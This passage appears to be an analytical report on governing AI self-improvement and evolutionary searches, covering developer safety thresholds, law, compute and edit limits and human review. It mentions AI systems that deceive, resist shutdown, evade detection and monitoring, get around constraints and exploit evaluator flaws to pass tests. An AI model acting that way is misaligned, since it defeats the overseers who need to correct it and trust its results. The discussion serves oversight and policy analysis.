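A developer can stop an evolutionary search between rounds and go back to an earlier candidate, so a poorly understood system in a sealed test environment may do no harm. The danger rises if the system can affect the outside world or if its developer doesn't notice the problem in time.

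Ecoffet and colleagues compare fox breeding with the release of cane toads in Australia. Breeders made foxes tame in only 30 generations. The toads, which were released to control a pest, caused great ecological damage and failed to control it. The breeders decided which foxes reproduced, but nobody could decide which toads did once they were in the wild. Developers of AI systems are in the breeders' position as long as they control which systems run and get copied. OpenAI's framework lists a model's ability to survive, copy itself and resist shutdown as a separate area of research.

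A lag can matter even when a system stays under control. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious software flaws in the first weeks of a project to protect important systems. The bottleneck in cyber defence then moved from finding flaws to fixing them. Defenders had the model first in this case, but attackers with the same ability could exploit flaws before they were fixed.

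A system could depart from what the search rewarded without being harmful. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that reason evolved because it helped people survive and reproduce, yet people use it to pursue justice, art and much else that evolution never selected for. This example shows that good outcomes are possible, but it doesn't give developers a way to ensure them.

In 2023, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition can act as selection even if no laboratory runs an evolutionary search, because companies and armed forces copy the AI systems that serve them best and drop the others. Systems that replace people, deceive them or gain influence could spread this way without anyone intending it. He suggested designing AI systems' motives carefully, restricting what the systems can do and building institutions that reward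 cooperation.

Clune had a similar worry about the search itself. If simulated worlds with ruthless competition produced general AI sooner, some groups would have a reason to use them, and the resulting AI might be violent or deceptive. He still published his proposal, partly because he thought society would pursue the fastest route anyway and should know the risks.

Markets can also discourage unsafe products. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Richard Socher's startup is teaching AI to build itself*, reports that Socher, the head of Recursive, gives capitalism as one of three reasons why self-improving AI won't end in apocalypse, and dismisses "very elaborate, very creative sci-fi scenarios". Customers have reason to avoid AI that deceives or fails them, but they can respond only to faults they notice, and they may not be affected when it harms other people.

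Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It argues that a pause by one company would mostly change which company leads. A joint pause would need well-funded laboratories in several countries to agree on what triggers it, what ends it and who decides. They would also have to detect cheating, and a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. Anthropic has a commercial interest in not pausing alone, but verification is still difficult.

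### Thresholds in safety frameworks

Some developers have published rules for when a model's capabilities require extra precautions. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, has two thresholds for AI self-improvement.

| Threshold | What it means | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| High | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Stronger security controls |
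| Critical | The model works as a superhuman research scientist, or it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time needed in 2024, sustained for several months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards and security controls |

OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from its o1 model to o3, and a step of that size would have to take only about four weeks to cross the threshold. The company's leaders decide whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. An internal safety group advises them, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

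*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticises the speed-based measure for responding so late. If "several months" means six, OpenAI would make two and a half years of progress at the 2024 pace before crossing the line. The superhuman-researcher test should give an earlier warning, but the framework doesn't say exactly how to measure that or what counts as a generation. The critique also notes that self-improvement was the only tracked category with no outside evaluators in the GPT-5.5 safety report.

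It proposes a halt when an independent body finds that a model can succeed half the time at tasks that would take a person two months. Mythos Preview could manage tasks of at least 16 hours, and Anthropic says the length of tasks models can complete has been doubling about every four months. If two months means about 340 working hours, the trend would reach the proposed limit roughly a year and a half after Mythos Preview. This limit would be clearer than OpenAI's, but Mythos Preview was already near the longest tasks METR could measure without creating new ones.

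According to the same critique, Anthropic's threshold was a doubling of the pace, while OpenAI's was a factor of five. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which is close to Anthropic's threshold and far below OpenAI's, though the companies may not measure pace in the same way.

Developers sometimes report that a model may have reached their highest threshold. In 2026, OpenAI announced that, based on test results and expert opinion, it could not rule out Critical capabilities in cybersecurity. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. Treating an uncertain case as a possible crossing of the threshold is a sensible precaution, but it works only if the tests show some sign of the capability.

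Competition may also weaken the rules. Fortune (2025) reported that the updated framework would let OpenAI consider releasing a model with Critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one.

### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents. In the European Union, a voluntary code of practice describes how developers can meet their obligations under the AI Act. Neither sets a maximum pace for automated AI research.

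OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company intends to comply with both. The risks it covers include a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage. It treats self-improvement as one possible cause of losing control of a model, and describes three tiers of capability. A model in the middle tier can reliably evade detection across several kinds of test. In the top tier, monitoring cannot reliably determine whether a model is evading human control.

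These tiers are hard to apply because a model that reaches the middle tier may be able to defeat the tests meant to place it there. OpenAI describes the tiers as exploratory, except those for self-improvement. It also treats a single measurement of capability as a lower bound, because better harnesses can bring out more of a model's ability, as the Darwin Gödel Machine showed.

The framework covers models that OpenAI has released, and some internal uses when the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. A search for better AI systems can run entirely inside a company, so outsiders depend largely on that company's disclosures to learn about it.

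Laws based on training compute can also miss this kind of progress, because a harness search doesn't train a model and so adds nothing to the total. Chen and colleagues cite an analysis that warns of a similar problem when companies use more compute to run models and less to train them. They think this is hardest to observe when a laboratory uses the results to train its next model.

### Limits on compute, editable parts and generations

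A limit on compute is the most direct way to restrict a search, because the search has to run every candidate. The limit's effect weakens as searches need fewer tests. If the number of tests needed for a given gain halves each year, a fixed limit allows twice as much progress each year as the year before.

Sakana AI, the Japanese company that helped develop the Darwin Gödel Machine, is trying to reduce that number. In 2026 it opened a laboratory for recursive self-improvement in Tokyo, aiming to make such progress possible on the computing budget of a country like Japan. The company cites ShinkaEvolve, which needed only 150 samples to solve an optimisation problem. That problem had a fast automatic test and the prompt included helpful hints, so the result is weak evidence about research on large models. But if Sakana AI succeeds more widely, limits on compute will have to become much stricter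 to have the same effect.

Sakana AI says its systems have drifted away from the conditions they were built for, passed benchmarks but failed in use, and found ways around their constraints. It calls these failures the central engineering problem of recursive self-improvement. heise's *AIs that program themselves* reports that the company has promised to publish its results, including negative ones, and to build verifiable safety mechanisms into its systems. The company's openness about past failures is useful, but the value of those mechanisms will depend on whether outsiders can test them.

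Developers can also restrict what a search may edit, for example by allowing changes to the harness but not to the weights, the evaluator or the logs. The model then limits what the harness can achieve until someone swaps in a better model. Chen and colleagues describe an argument that safety controls should run outside the agent's own software, because an agent that can change its surroundings may be able to change any control within them. These measures prevent a candidate from rewriting the evaluator, but the candidate can still exploit a flaw in how the evaluator scores.

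Limiting the number of generations in a search restricts how many changes can build on one another, but not how much each change adds. A language model can put several improvements into one edit, and a later search can start from the final candidate of the previous one.

Requiring a person to approve each change before the search builds on it would limit the search to the pace of human review. In the eight-day AIDE² run, a two-hour review of each of the seven accepted rewrites would have added 14 hours, or about 7%. At that scale, a search can't get ahead of its reviewers unless they approve changes they don't understand. Review would take much more time if a company ran thousands of searches at once, or if changes took weeks to understand.

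Limits of any kind are hard to enforce between competitors. Chen and colleagues found no established method for showing that a training loop is not improving itself beyond an agreed threshold. A developer could therefore keep to its limits but be unable to prove it to its rivals.
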